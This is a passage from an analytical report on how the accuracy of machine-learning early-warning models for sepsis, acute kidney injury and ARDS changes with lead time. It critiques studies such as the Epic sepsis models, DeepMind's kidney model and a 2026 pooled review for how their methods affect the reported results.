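| Burdick and colleagues, main test | Held-out patients from 461 US hospitals | Fixed lead time | 0.93 at onset, 0.83 at 48 hours |
| Burdick and colleagues, outside test | One hospital in West Virginia | Fixed lead time | 0.95 at onset, 0.75 at 48 hours |
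| Danish model | Inpatients from four record systems | Fixed lead time | 0.86 at 3 hours, 0.76 at 24 hours |
| *Event Prediction Model* | Intensive care | Hours in advance | 0.77 at 2 hours, 0.75 at 4, 0.74 at 6 |
| Moor and colleagues, same database | Intensive care | Achieved lead time, median 3.7 hours | 0.85 per stay |
| Moor and colleagues, new database | Intensive care | Achieved lead time, median 1.75 hours | 0.76 per stay |
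| Epic v1, Michigan | 38,455 hospital stays | Any time before onset | 0.63 per stay |
| Epic v2, Wong and colleagues | 227,091 visits, four health systems | Look-ahead window | 0.75–0.86 for 4 hours, 0.75–0.85 for 12 hours, 0.72–0.83 for the rest of the stay |

The change within a row is more informative than the differences between rows. The rows are not comparable because the patients, definitions of sepsis and methods all differ.

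### Fixed lead times up to two days

Burdick and colleagues used boosted trees with only age and six vital signs as inputs, with each vital sign taken at the time of prediction and one and two hours earlier. They trained the model on 80% of the records from the 461 hospitals and tested it on the other 20%, then on patients from Cabell Huntington Hospital in West Virginia. Some of the authors worked for Dascena, a San Francisco company. The main dataset is named after the company, and the code is proprietary.

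At the West Virginia hospital, the AUROC was 0.948 at onset and 0.752 two days earlier. If 5% of non-cases trigger an alert, the bell-curve formula from the earlier section implies that the model would catch about 74% of cases at onset and about 25% 48 hours earlier. The formula fits this model fairly well. At onset, it predicts a sensitivity of 81% for a specificity of 92%, and the measured sensitivity was 80%. On the held-out patients from the 461 hospitals, the same calculation gives a fall in cases caught from about 67% to 38%.

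Part of this fall comes from starting the curve at onset. Burdick and colleagues set onset at the first hour in which a patient had two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction. Three of the four signs of inflammation (temperature, heart rate and breathing rate) are also inputs to the model. At a lead time of zero, the model therefore uses some of the measurements that define onset, so 0.948 measures detection rather than prediction. A fairer curve would start an hour or more before onset.

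The 48-hour result has its own problems. It includes only patients who stayed longer than 48 hours, and each patient without severe sepsis was assigned a random time in their stay as an artificial onset. Before shorter stays were excluded, only 182 of the 20,647 visits to the West Virginia hospital involved severe sepsis, so few cases can have remained at 48 hours. Burdick and colleagues also found that results at that hospital varied more at longer lead times.

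Sepsis was rare enough in the study to make most alerts false even at onset. If 0.9% of the tested patients had sepsis, the same rate as across all visits, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 92% would give a PPV of about 8%. The researchers also identified cases by billing code, because patients without sepsis rarely receive one. But the codes miss many real cases, and an alert on one of those patients would count as false.

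Burdick and colleagues stress that their model did better 48 hours ahead than older scores did at onset. On the main test set, the model's AUROC was 0.827 at 48 hours, compared with 0.725 for MEWS, 0.716 for SOFA and 0.655 for SIRS at onset. At the West Virginia hospital the margin was tiny, and the older scores' figures came from the main dataset. The SIRS result also looks wrong. Every case had at least two signs of inflammation at onset by definition, so a threshold of one sign should have had a sensitivity of 100%, but the reported figure was 87%. The researchers probably calculated the score from different or averaged measurements, which would make the older scores look worse than they are.

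### Steep and flat curves

Reviews of sepsis prediction include models whose accuracy falls steeply as lead time increases and others whose accuracy barely changes. In the earlier example from Muralitharan and colleagues, the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.74 over four hours of lead time. *A scoping review of machine learning for sepsis prediction* describes some models as consistent between one and six hours ahead and others as dependable at 12, 24 and 48 hours. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, an intensive-care model called DeepAISE had an AUROC of 0.90 four hours ahead and remained competitive up to 12 hours.

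Some accuracy curves look flat only because they cover a short range of lead times. In *Event Prediction Model*, the AUROC on the test patients fell by 0.028 between two and six hours, or 0.007 per hour. This was a steeper fall than for the Danish model, whose AUROC fell by less than 0.005 per hour between three and 24 hours, or the 461-hospital model, whose AUROC fell by an average of about 0.002 per hour over 48 hours. The results in *Event Prediction Model* were also noisy, since on the development patients the same type of model did better at six hours (0.761) than at four (0.739).

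The 0.88 in the steep example was measured at onset, so part of that curve's drop probably comes from the change from detecting sepsis to predicting it. Much of the disagreement between reviews may therefore come from where each curve starts and how many hours ahead it extends. A model could be equally accurate at 12 and 48 hours, but that result would be consistent with a score that mainly measures baseline risk.

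### One alarm per stay in intensive care

Moor and colleagues designed their system so that its accuracy would be harder to overstate. The main model, a neural network, used only vital signs, laboratory results and information derived from them. The researchers left out antibiotics, intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, so that the model could not identify sepsis from a doctor's decision to start treatment. They trained it to recognise sepsis from six hours before onset, and each stay could trigger only one alarm.

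The model was trained and tested separately on four databases from the United States, Switzerland and the Netherlands. On new patients from the same database, it had an average AUROC of 0.847. At the threshold that caught 80% of cases, 39% of alarms were correct, and the median alarm came 3.7 hours before sepsis onset.

For each database, the researchers then combined the models trained on the other three by taking the highest score at each hour. The average AUROC was 0.761, 29% of alarms were correct, and the median lead time was 1.75 hours. Staff would check 3.4 patients per sepsis case found instead of 2.5, a loss of PPV that the researchers call minor, and would have less than half as much warning time. A lead time measured at the hospital that supplied the training data can therefore overstate the warning time at another hospital.

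Those PPVs also depend on how common sepsis is. The researchers calculated them after adjusting every test set so that 17% of stays involved sepsis, the average across their databases. The figures imply a specificity of about 75% on familiar data and 60% on unfamiliar data. In a hospital where 3% of patients develop sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give PPVs of about 9% and 6%. General wards also take fewer measurements than intensive care units, so the real PPVs there could be lower.

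### The first Epic model and the simpler scores

The Michigan test of v1 covered stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and 2,552 of them (7%) involved sepsis. The team counted only scores from before patients met its criteria for sepsis. The per-stay AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported from three sites. It was close to the 0.62 that Kamran and colleagues later found at the same hospital for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria.

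At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, v1 flagged 18% of all stays and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021), if the system raised one alert per patient, staff would have to evaluate 15 patients to find one who eventually developed sepsis. If they re-evaluated a patient every time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need 109 evaluations per case. The figure of 15 does not quite fit the study's PPV of 12%, which implies about eight patients per case, so the team probably counted the two differently.

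Few alerts identified sepsis that staff had not treated promptly. Of the 843 sepsis cases that v1 flagged, 183 had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays with an alert. Staff gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the sepsis patients whom v1 missed, according to Healthcare Innovation.

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study, objecting that the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach without the tuning that hospitals do before they switch the model on. Tuning the threshold could change the sensitivity and the number of alerts, but not the AUROC. A member of the Michigan team explained the disagreement differently, telling the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used another definition of when sepsis begins.

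Later tests mostly matched the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of v1, covering 922,754 patients, and found an average AUROC of 0.65, though results varied widely between hospitals.

The threshold matters more for timeliness. In 2023, researchers compared v1 with simpler scores on 60,507 admissions to five US hospitals, 1,663 of which involved sepsis. They set time zero at 15 minutes before the first qualifying antibiotic or culture order, then measured when each score turned positive.

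| Score | Median time after time zero |
|---|---|
| SIRS | 7 minutes |
| SOFA | 28 minutes |
| Epic v1, threshold of 8 | 68 minutes |
| Quick SOFA, a three-item bedside version | 74 minutes |

The v1 score crossed the threshold a median of about 53 minutes after a doctor had ordered cultures or antibiotics. At least three-quarters of the crossings came after time zero. By contrast, SIRS was positive at least 105 minutes before time zero in a quarter of cases.

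Becker's Hospital Review reported that the model was more accurate than the existing tools at its highest thresholds, but was slower and missed more true cases. The simpler scores were faster partly because they were positive in so many patients, as the SIRS figures in the section on weakening signals show. SOFA also had a built-in advantage, because the study's definition of sepsis required organ dysfunction, which SOFA measures.

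Epic's point about tuning has some force here. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and the researchers measured the model's lead time at 8, which had the best balance of sensitivity and specificity but gives the latest alerts in that range. A hospital that chose 5 would get earlier alerts, but with an AUROC of about 0.65, each extra hour of warning would bring many more false ones.

### The second Epic model at four health systems

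Wong and colleagues kept each site's threshold fixed and lengthened the look-ahead window from 4 hours to 12 hours and then to the rest of the stay. The lead times in the table cover the 60% of cases the model caught at that threshold, and the last column gives the share of cases that began in the emergency department.

| | AUROC: 4 hours, 12 hours, rest of stay | Number needed to evaluate: 4 hours, 12 hours, rest of stay | Median achieved lead time | Began in emergency department |
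|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.75, 0.75, 0.72 | 69, 35, 8 | 7.3 hours | 39% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.82, 0.81, 0.79 | 60, 26, 4 | 10.3 hours | 44% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.86, 0.84, 0.76 | 24, 22, 7 | 1.9 hours | 72% |
| MetroHealth | 0.86, 0.85, 0.83 | 43, 21, 4 | 4.2 hours | 60% |

Lengthening the window from 4 to 12 hours lowered AUROC by at most 0.02 at any site, while the best and worst sites differed by 0.11 at 4 hours. A hospital choosing between the two windows would therefore learn more from a test on its own patients than from the average curve. Even with the 4-hour window, only 25% to 44% of the scores from the last four hours before onset were high enough to trigger an alert at the threshold that eventually caught 60% of sepsis visits.

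The longer window roughly halved the number needed to evaluate at three sites but barely changed it at Emory, probably because sepsis began early there, at a median of 3.7 hours after arrival. More than half of Emory's sepsis patients had no scores from more than four hours before onset, so a 12-hour window added little. Michigan's median was 8.7 hours, and a quarter of its cases began after almost 27 hours.

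Emory's AUROC then fell from 0.84 to 0.76 when the window covered the rest of the stay. The model produces a score every 15 minutes, so a patient whose sepsis begins 3.7 hours after arrival has about 15 scores, and one whose sepsis begins on the fifth day has more than 400. The 0.76 therefore probably reflects mainly a minority of patients with late sepsis, most of whose scores come from days before onset. The number needed to evaluate still fell to 7, as expected with a longer window. Wong and colleagues suggest that such a long window could suit actions that apply to a whole visit, such as adding a patient to a sepsis watchlist.

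The two sites with the highest AUROCs, Emory and MetroHealth, had the shortest warnings. With only four sites, this could be chance, but the timing of the cases could also explain it. A patient who develops sepsis within hours of arrival often looks ill and is easy to identify, but no system can warn about that patient a day ahead. Michigan and Oregon treat more complex patients, and more of their cases began after admission. That gives the model more time to raise an alert but makes sepsis harder to identify.

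Some of the extra warning time at those sites may be coincidence, because Wong and colleagues measured it from the first score above the threshold, however early in the stay that was. In Oregon, a quarter of the patients the system caught had their first alert more than 81 hours before onset. The 48-hour limit that Valik and colleagues used would have excluded those alerts.

v1 also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to research described in University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Dutta and colleagues found a similar pattern for v2, which did best in the emergency department and worst in intensive care.

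At the University of Michigan, the number needed to evaluate for sepsis within four hours was 109 with v1 in 2021 and 69 with v2. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different sepsis definitions, thresholds and exclusions. Still, the figures suggest that even with the better model, staff would need to make dozens of checks to find each case of sepsis that is about to begin.

### Why the pooled figures seem to favour earlier predictions

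*AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, published in September 2026, combined 34 studies. The average AUROC was 0.894 for lead times of up to four hours and 0.926 for longer ones. The paper lists a company, AITRICS, among its affiliations. Its authors do not claim that prediction is easier at longer lead times, but they publish each study's AUROC and lead time, so readers can check how much the result depends on the authors' choices.

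The review's four-hour dividing line was not in the registered plan, and moving it changes the result. Averaging the published AUROCs with equal weights, on the log-odds scale the review used, gives 0.894 for the shorter lead times and 0.927 for the longer ones, almost exactly the review's own figures. With the line at six hours, the same method gives 0.922 for the shorter lead times and 0.915 for the longer ones, so the order reverses. Eight studies with lead times of five or six hours move into the shorter group, and several of them reported AUROCs of 0.94 or more.

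The review also lists some results at the wrong lead time. It gives the 461-hospital study a lead time of 48 hours and an AUROC of 0.948, but 0.948 is the West Virginia result at onset, and the result at 48 hours was 0.752. It lists Moor and colleagues' study at 3.7 hours, which is the median lead time achieved by a model trained to predict sepsis six hours ahead. For the Danish model, it includes the result at three hours but omits the lower one at 24 hours.

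The gap between the averages shrinks from 0.032 to 0.006 if the 461-hospital study's onset result is grouped with the short lead times, and Moor and colleagues' study and the 48-hour and 24-hour results are grouped with the long ones. The averages are then about 0.908 for short lead times and 0.914 for long ones. Other entries may have similar problems that only a check of every original paper would reveal.

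The studies define sepsis less uniformly than the review suggests. It classes 32 of the 34 as using Sepsis-3, but one of those appeared in 2015, a year before the Sepsis-3 definition. *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, which tested a model at Duke University, defined sepsis by signs of inflammation, a blood culture order and organ failure. Burdick and colleagues used billing codes.

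Differences in method can affect reported accuracy more than lead time does. Two of the studies predicted sepsis six hours ahead using the same PhysioNet dataset of 40,336 patients, and reported AUROCs of 0.980 and 0.892. That gap is almost three times the one between the review's short and long lead times. Fourteen of the 34 studies used public datasets, and nine of those used MIMIC-III, so the 34 results come from fewer than 34 separate groups of patients.

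The review's prediction intervals, which estimate the range of AUROCs to expect in a new setting, run from 0.629 to 0.977 for the short lead times and from 0.685 to 0.986 for the long ones. These intervals are too wide for a hospital to use either average to predict how a model would perform on its own patients.

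## Kidney and lung injury: accuracy from hours to two days ahead

Sepsis alerts typically come a few hours before onset. Studies of kidney injury models often report warnings a day or more ahead, with AUROCs that barely fall as the lead time grows. Part of that difference probably arises because the main blood test doctors use to diagnose kidney injury doesn't change until hours after the kidneys have started to fail.

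### How far creatinine lags behind the injury

Muscle produces creatinine at a fairly steady rate. When the kidneys filter less, it builds up slowly, because it spreads through all the water in the body. A standard equation describes the process:

V × dC/dt = G − GFR × C

Here C is the creatinine concentration, V is the volume of body water, G is the rate at which the body produces creatinine, and GFR (the glomerular filtration rate) is the volume that the kidneys filter each minute.

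Take a person with 42 litres of body water, a creatinine level of 1.0 mg/dL and a GFR of 100 mL per minute. The level is steady, so production must equal removal, which is 1 mg per minute. If filtration suddenly drops to a lower value, GFR′, the level rises towards G/GFR′ along the curve

C(t) = C∞ − (C∞ − 1.0) × e^(−t/τ), where C∞ = G/GFR′ and τ = V/GFR′.

If filtration halves, C∞ is 2.0 mg/dL and τ is 14 hours. Creatinine has risen by 0.3 mg/dL, enough for stage 1, when e^(−t/14) = 0.7, after about 5 hours. The table below shows the same calculation for other losses of filtration.

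| Fall in filtration | Level that creatinine approaches | Time to rise by 0.3 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | No limit | 2 hours |
| 75% | 4.0 mg/dL | 3 hours |
| 50% | 2.0 mg/dL | 5 hours |
| 30% | 1.43 mg/dL | 12 hours |
| 25% | 1.33 mg/dL | 21 hours |
| 20% | 1.25 mg/dL | Never |

A rise in creatinine appears in the record only after a blood test. If a ward tests once a day, the next test comes on average 12 hours after creatinine crosses the threshold, so a 50% loss of kidney function would be recorded about 17 hours late and a 30% loss about 24 hours late. Intravenous fluid can add to the delay by diluting creatinine. Four litres would lower a level of 1.3 mg/dL to about 1.19.

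These figures roughly match clinical estimates. Creatinine can take 24 to 48 hours to rise after filtration falls, according to Bakhit, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026) in *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, cite estimates that significant damage begins about 48 hours before diagnosis.

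A "48-hour" warning may therefore partly be detecting an injury that has already happened. Suppose filtration halves at 03:00 and the laboratory measures creatinine at 06:00 every day. The first result is 1.19 mg/dL, too small a rise to count as kidney injury. The next day's result is 1.85, and the record puts onset at 06:00 that day. A model that raises an alert on the first result is credited with 24 hours of lead time, although filtration had already halved. The alert may still give doctors new information, but it comes too late to prevent the original damage.

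*Acute kidney injury prediction for non-critical care patients* (Adiyeke, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes models that predicted stage 2 or worse acute kidney injury within 48 hours on ordinary wards in Florida and Pittsburgh, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.83. The three most influential inputs were an estimate of kidney filtration calculated from changes in creatinine, the patient's recent load of drugs that can harm the kidneys, and urea nitrogen, another waste product.

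The model also made predictions for patients who were already at stage 1. In Florida, 7% of them progressed to stage 2 or worse, compared with 0.3% of patients with no kidney injury. In Pittsburgh, the figures were 11% and 1%. A model that did little more than recognise stage 1 would therefore have found many of the patients most at risk.

Detection of existing injury can't explain every early prediction. Le, Allen and colleagues (2020), in *Development and Validation of a Convolutional Neural Network Model*, predicted stage 2 or 3 kidney injury in intensive care 72 hours ahead without relying on changes in creatinine. Their model had an AUROC of 0.85 and a PPV of 25% in a group where 5.2% developed the condition. They tested it only on held-out patients from the same database, and most of the researchers worked for the company that developed the model.

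### The DeepMind model and its re-evaluation

In 2019, Google's AI subsidiary DeepMind published the best-known model for predicting kidney injury, a neural network developed on the records of 703,782 adults treated by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Up to 48 hours ahead, it predicted 55.8% of all episodes in hospital and 90.2% of those that later needed dialysis. It gave two false alerts for every true one, a PPV of 33%.

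An alert counts as correct if kidney injury occurs at any time in the next 48 hours, so the lead time varies. Of the false alerts, 49% came during stays in which the patient did have kidney injury, but either before the alert or more than 48 hours after it. Some of the alerts that came more than 48 hours ahead might still be useful to a doctor.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Make Clinical Decision Better?*, a 2021 review, reports AUROCs of 0.934 for a 24-hour window, 0.921 for 48 hours and 0.914 for 72 hours. Each window includes the shorter ones. If onsets were spread evenly over the three days, these figures would imply an AUROC of about 0.91 for onsets 24 to 48 hours away and 0.90 for those 48 to 72 hours away.

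The decline is therefore small even without the overlap. One likely reason is that many of the other patients in hospital had very little chance of kidney injury at any time.

In the original data, 94% of the patients were men. According to the University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*, researchers there reconstructed parts of the model and tested it on 278,813 stays at 118 veterans' hospitals and 165,359 at Michigan. It did worse for women in both groups. Adding 10 decision trees trained on Michigan patients to the original 160 improved the model's overall performance at Michigan and narrowed the gap between the sexes there.

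But when the researchers applied the extended model to veterans, the gap between men and women grew. A gap remained after they matched women from the two health systems, so differences in the patients' characteristics did not fully explain it. The researchers suspect that the veterans' hospitals treat men and women differently in ways that affect the data. The rebuilt model used decision trees instead of DeepMind's neural network, so the study tested the approach rather than the original software.

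*An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction* found no such problem in intensive care. Its models transferred between men and women without difficulty once the researchers had corrected for how common kidney injury was in each group. Both findings may be right, since intensive-care staff monitor every patient closely, while the amount of testing varies more on ordinary wards.

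### A fixed 48 hours instead of a window

Chua, Zheng and colleagues ran a harder test in *Health Care Analytics With Time-Invariant and Time-Variant Feature Importance* (2021), using only laboratory results from at least 48 hours before onset. The data covered 20,732 admissions to a Singapore hospital, of which 911 (4.4%) involved kidney injury. Their model's AUROC was 0.81, versus 0.79 for a simple regression on the same data. The table shows two alert thresholds.

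| Risk threshold | Alerts | True alerts | Share of episodes caught | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 699 | 233 | 26% | 2 |
| 5% | 3,746 | 547 | 60% | 6 |

Lowering the threshold caught another 314 episodes but added 2,733 false alerts, almost nine for each extra episode. The additional alerts were less accurate than the average of six false alerts per true alert suggests.

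With two false alerts for every true one, DeepMind's network caught 55.8% of episodes and the Singapore model caught 26%. DeepMind's network got credit for alerts in the last 48 hours before an episode, when the signs are strongest, while the Singapore model could not use those hours. Lead time is not the only difference, because DeepMind also had far more data and more kinds of it.

Even the 26% is probably too high. The table covers all 911 episodes, but the test set held only a tenth of the admissions, so most of the alerts were for patients used to train the model. Chua and colleagues also counted back from the last creatinine test for patients without kidney injury, which favours the model in the same way as counting back from discharge.

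### Warning times in intensive care

The intensive-care model from Hourani and colleagues, with its 24-hour window, had an AUROC of 0.88 in the patients used to develop it, 0.84 in patients admitted to the same Boston hospital in 2020–2022, and 0.82 in the seven north-eastern hospitals. Its AUROC was lower for patients with sepsis, at 0.79 in both test groups.

The researchers describe the model as catching about three-quarters of impending cases 24 hours in advance. That figure is the sensitivity for individual predictions, which counts onset at any time in the prediction window. The shares of episodes were much lower when the researchers counted them by the time from first alert to onset.

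| Warning of more than | Episodes caught, 2020–2022 patients | Episodes caught, north-eastern hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 30.6% | 32.8% |
| 12 hours | 24.4% | 27.3% |
| 18 hours | 20.1% | 23.2% |
| 24 hours | 16.0% | 19.4% |

About two-thirds of episodes therefore had at most six hours of warning, if any. Both sets of figures can be right if many injuries began soon after the patient reached intensive care. Such a patient might have only one prediction before onset, while a patient whose injury began on the fourth day could have four correct predictions inside the window and count four times towards the sensitivity.

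Among the episodes with more than six hours of warning, over half had more than 24 hours. These patients may have had high scores for most of their stay because they were already at high risk, although a slow decline in kidney function would produce the same pattern.

The alert burden was modest, at 0.19 alerts per patient per day in the 2020–2022 group and 0.21 in the north-eastern hospitals, or about four alerts a day in a 20-bed unit. Between 16% and 21% of stays had two or more alerts.

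These counts probably treat a run of high scores as one alert. The model scored each patient four times a day, and its sensitivity and specificity imply that an average of about 1.2 of those scores were above the threshold in the 2020–2022 group, and 0.9 in the north-eastern hospitals. A hospital that sent a message for every high score would send four to six times as many alerts as these counts show.

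Hourani and colleagues also left missing results blank so that the model could learn from which tests doctors had ordered. Some of its accuracy may therefore come from concerns doctors already had, as in the sepsis models.

### The kidney curve at hospitals that did not train the model

Lee and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how accuracy changes with lead time. They trained models on admissions to Ilsan Hospital in South Korea and tested them there, at a second Korean hospital in Chuncheon, and on MIMIC-IV intensive-care patients in Boston. Like the sepsis review discussed earlier, the paper lists the company AITRICS among its affiliations.

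They trained a separate version for each lead time. The table gives the AUROC for one type of neural network, a transformer.

| Version trained and tested at | Ilsan | Chuncheon | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.962 |
| 48 hours before | 0.907 | 0.822 | 0.900 |
| 72 hours before | 0.901 | 0.776 | 0.713 |

As the lead time increased to 72 hours, the AUROC fell by 0.02 at Ilsan, the hospital that supplied the training data. It fell by 0.14 in Chuncheon and 0.25 in Boston. The 72-hour model had probably learned patterns specific to Ilsan, such as its testing habits. The researchers also split the Ilsan data by admission instead of by patient, so a few people may have been in both the training and the test data.

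Results from one hospital system can therefore understate how much accuracy falls as lead time increases for kidney injury. DeepMind's AUROCs for 24, 48 and 72 hours came from the same veterans' system as its training data, so its accuracy could also fall more sharply with lead time elsewhere.

Lee and colleagues then ran each version every 12 hours from 72 hours before onset until onset. The transformer trained at onset improved steadily as onset approached.

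| | 72 hours before onset | At onset |
|---|---|---|
| Ilsan | 0.806 | 0.958 |
| Chuncheon | 0.765 | 0.947 |
| Boston | 0.732 | 0.981 |

If 5% of patients without kidney injury trigger an alert, applying the bell-curve formula from earlier to the Ilsan results implies that alerts would catch about 34% of cases at 72 hours and 79% at onset. The onset figure measures detection rather than prediction, because by then the laboratory results include the creatinine value that defines the injury.

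Versions trained on data from longer before onset did badly in this test. One network trained at 72 hours had an AUROC of 0.738 in Boston three days before onset but 0.513 at onset, when the signs should have been clearest. Its training data excluded the final three days. Another type of network had the highest AUROC at Ilsan in the ordinary test, 0.961, but in the repeated test staff would have had to check 18 to 564 patients per case, depending on the hospital.

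This test comes close to the design described earlier for isolating lead time. The researchers included only cases with at least 72 hours of data before onset, so the cases were the same at every lead time. They also matched the timing for patients without kidney injury, but that group could shrink at longer lead times. In Boston, three-quarters of patients stayed 2.5 days or less, so few could have had data from 72 hours before their reference time.

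The requirement also excluded early injuries, which are common in intensive care. Only 4.9% of the Boston patients counted as cases, although more than half of intensive-care patients develop kidney injury. The curve therefore applies to injuries that begin after several days in hospital.

The transformer's median warning was surprisingly long, at 73 to 93 hours across the three sites. Cases only had to spend 96 hours in hospital, so many of the first alerts must have come early in the stay. As with the long sepsis warnings, some probably reflected ongoing risk rather than a coming injury.

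### What other kidney studies add

Bakhit and colleagues reviewed 13 models from 2021 to 2026 that predicted kidney injury 24 or 48 hours ahead. Tests on the developers' own data gave AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.99, while tests on other hospitals, later patients or live data gave 0.58 to 0.87. The 0.99 came from a study with no outside test, and Bakhit and colleagues warn that it may reflect overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data.

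The simple average of the published AUROCs on the developers' own data is 0.86 for 24-hour models and 0.85 for 48-hour models. As in the sepsis review, the differences between studies are far larger than any effect of lead time. One 48-hour model had an AUROC of 0.72 on its developers' data, 0.58 in American intensive-care units and 0.80 in a Chinese hospital.

Warning times for kidney injury were longer than those for sepsis in most studies that reported them. Epic's model for hospital-acquired kidney injury gave a median warning of 21.6 hours before stage 1, with an AUROC of 0.76 across 39,891 stays. According to the review, it was better at ruling out low-risk patients than at finding high-risk ones. A Chinese model gave median warnings of 54 to 90 hours at external hospitals, with a PPV of 24%.

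*Internal and External Validation of a Machine Learning Risk Score* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2020) tested a score on about 500,000 admissions to six US hospitals and found that alerts came nearly a day and a half before the event.

These warnings are also longer when the illness begins late in a stay, as with sepsis. In the Singapore study, kidney injury began a median of six days after admission, and the researchers had excluded cases from the first 48 hours.

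### Lung injury over two days

Evidence on lung injury is more limited. The clearest picture of how accuracy changes with lead time comes from a boosted-tree model for ARDS, made by the company that built the 461-hospital sepsis model. Its developers used 9,919 intensive-care visits in Boston and trained a separate version for each lead time. The inputs were vital signs, laboratory results, some treatments, and the text of X-ray and scan reports converted into numbers. The last column uses the bell-curve formula.

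| Hours before onset | AUROC | Cases caught if 5% of non-cases trigger an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.905 | 58% |
| 12 | 0.827 | 38% |
| 24 | 0.810 | 34% |
| 48 | 0.790 | 31% |

About two-thirds of the fall in AUROC came in the first 12 hours. The next 36 hours cost only 0.037.

This is probably because the onset version used measurements closely related to the definition of ARDS. The developers left out the P/F ratio and the ventilator pressure, which set the onset time, but included fingertip oxygen readings and reports describing shadows on the lungs. Twelve hours earlier, many of those patients would still have had better oxygen levels and clearer X-rays.

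Ventilation probably explains another part of the drop. Patients could meet this definition only with machine support for breathing, and many of the other patients had none. When the developers repeated the test on patients who had spent at least an hour on a ventilator, the AUROC was 0.843 at onset and 0.858 twelve hours before, so the early drop disappeared. The comparison group was now sicker, and cases were harder to distinguish from it at onset.

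The AUROCs in that second test were 0.810 at 24 hours and 0.790 at 48 hours, identical to those for all patients. An exact match at both lead times is unlikely, so one pair may be a reporting error.

At 12 hours, the main version had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 82%. About a third of its alerts would be correct if 10% of intensive-care patients develop ARDS, but only about a tenth would be if 2.4% do, the rate in a Michigan study described below. The test used no data from other hospitals.

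### Smaller lung studies

A study of 2,078 intensive-care patients in Atlanta, 128 of them with ARDS, combined heart signals from bedside ECG monitors with medical-record data to predict ARDS. The combined model had an AUROC of 0.79 six hours before onset and 0.76 at 12 hours, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 for the ECG alone. The most influential input in the combined 12-hour model was whether the patient was on a ventilator.

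A later study by many of the same researchers, *Continuous Physiologic Markers of Heart Rate Variability Derived From Bedside Electrocardiogram* (Marshall, Shi and colleagues, 2025), had much better results at the same 12-hour lead time. Its AUROC was 0.92 for the combined model and 0.86 for the ECG alone. The 0.16 difference between the two studies' combined models is larger than the drop in AUROC from onset to 48 hours in the boosted-tree study.

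The newer study had only 62 patients with ARDS and 699 matched patients without it. With so few cases, the true AUROC could be anywhere from about 0.87 to 0.97, a much wider range than the published interval of 0.91 to 0.93. The PPV of 58% also depends on the researchers' choice of about 11 comparison patients per case. If that PPV is per patient, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 28% in a group where 2.4% develop ARDS.

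Zeiberg, Prahlad and colleagues, in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification for acute respiratory distress syndrome* (2019), took more care over the diagnosis. At least two intensive-care doctors read the chart of every patient whose oxygen levels were low enough for the diagnosis, and they set the time of onset. The model made one prediction per patient, using the previous six hours of data, when the patient first needed more than three litres of extra oxygen a minute.

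In a test on 1,122 patients from the following year, 27 of whom developed ARDS, the AUROC was 0.81. The model flagged the riskiest 15% of patients and caught 15 of the 27 cases, a sensitivity of 56%. The PPV was 9%, so staff would check about 11 flagged patients with low oxygen to find one who would develop ARDS. Sensitivity was higher for patients who developed it sooner after the prediction, but 27 cases split into three time groups are too few for a reliable curve.

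*Predictive Modeling of Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome Using Machine Learning*, a 2025 systematic review by Yang, Zeng and colleagues, combined 17 studies with 148,384 patients and found a pooled AUROC of 0.74, a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 68%. If 10% of patients developed ARDS, about one alert in five would be right. The review can't show how accuracy changes with lead time, because it did not compare lead times and some of the studies did not report how long before onset they had taken their measurements.

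The reviewers rated 14 of the 17 studies at high risk of bias. In six, including the earlier ECG study, the main concern about the outcome was that models used inputs directly related to the definition of ARDS, such as the P/F ratio. Accuracy also tended to be lower in larger studies, which often means small studies overstate it.

### Why the kidney and lung curves differ

The lung curve changes sharply in the last 12 hours before onset and is nearly flat before that. The kidney curve from Lee and colleagues is more gradual. The AUROC of the transformer trained at onset typically rose by 0.039 for each 12 hours closer to onset, which is about the total rise divided evenly across the 12-hour steps. If most of the rise had come in one jump near onset, the typical step would have been smaller.

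Accuracy changes gradually with lead time largely because of creatinine. The kidneys may have been failing for a day or more before the recorded onset of injury. During that time creatinine and urea rise slowly, but not yet enough to meet the definition of kidney injury, and each new blood test gives the model a little more evidence.

Oxygen levels can fall within minutes, so the definition of ARDS has no comparable built-in delay. But this model's onset time also depended on the patient being on a ventilator and having had an arterial blood sample and an X-ray or scan. Doctors decide on all three, and a patient can go from meeting none of the criteria to meeting all of them in an hour, even if their lungs have worsened over a day.

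Further from onset, the lung model probably depends mostly on the patient's baseline risk. Its AUROC 48 hours ahead is 0.79, almost the same as the 0.78 of the emergency-department lung injury score, which uses only what staff know when the patient arrives. Two days of extra monitoring seem to add little until the lungs begin to fail.

The comparison is only approximate, because the lung figures come from one Boston database with a separately trained model at each lead time, while the gradual kidney curve comes from a single model run repeatedly. When kidney models were also trained separately for each lead time in Boston, their accuracy fell by 0.25 as lead time increased to 72 hours, more than the lung model lost over 48 hours. Most of the kidney models' fall came between 48 and 72 hours. That far ahead, the kidney damage is estimated not to have started, so the model has to forecast the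 injury instead of detecting it.

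## Whether an earlier warning helps patients

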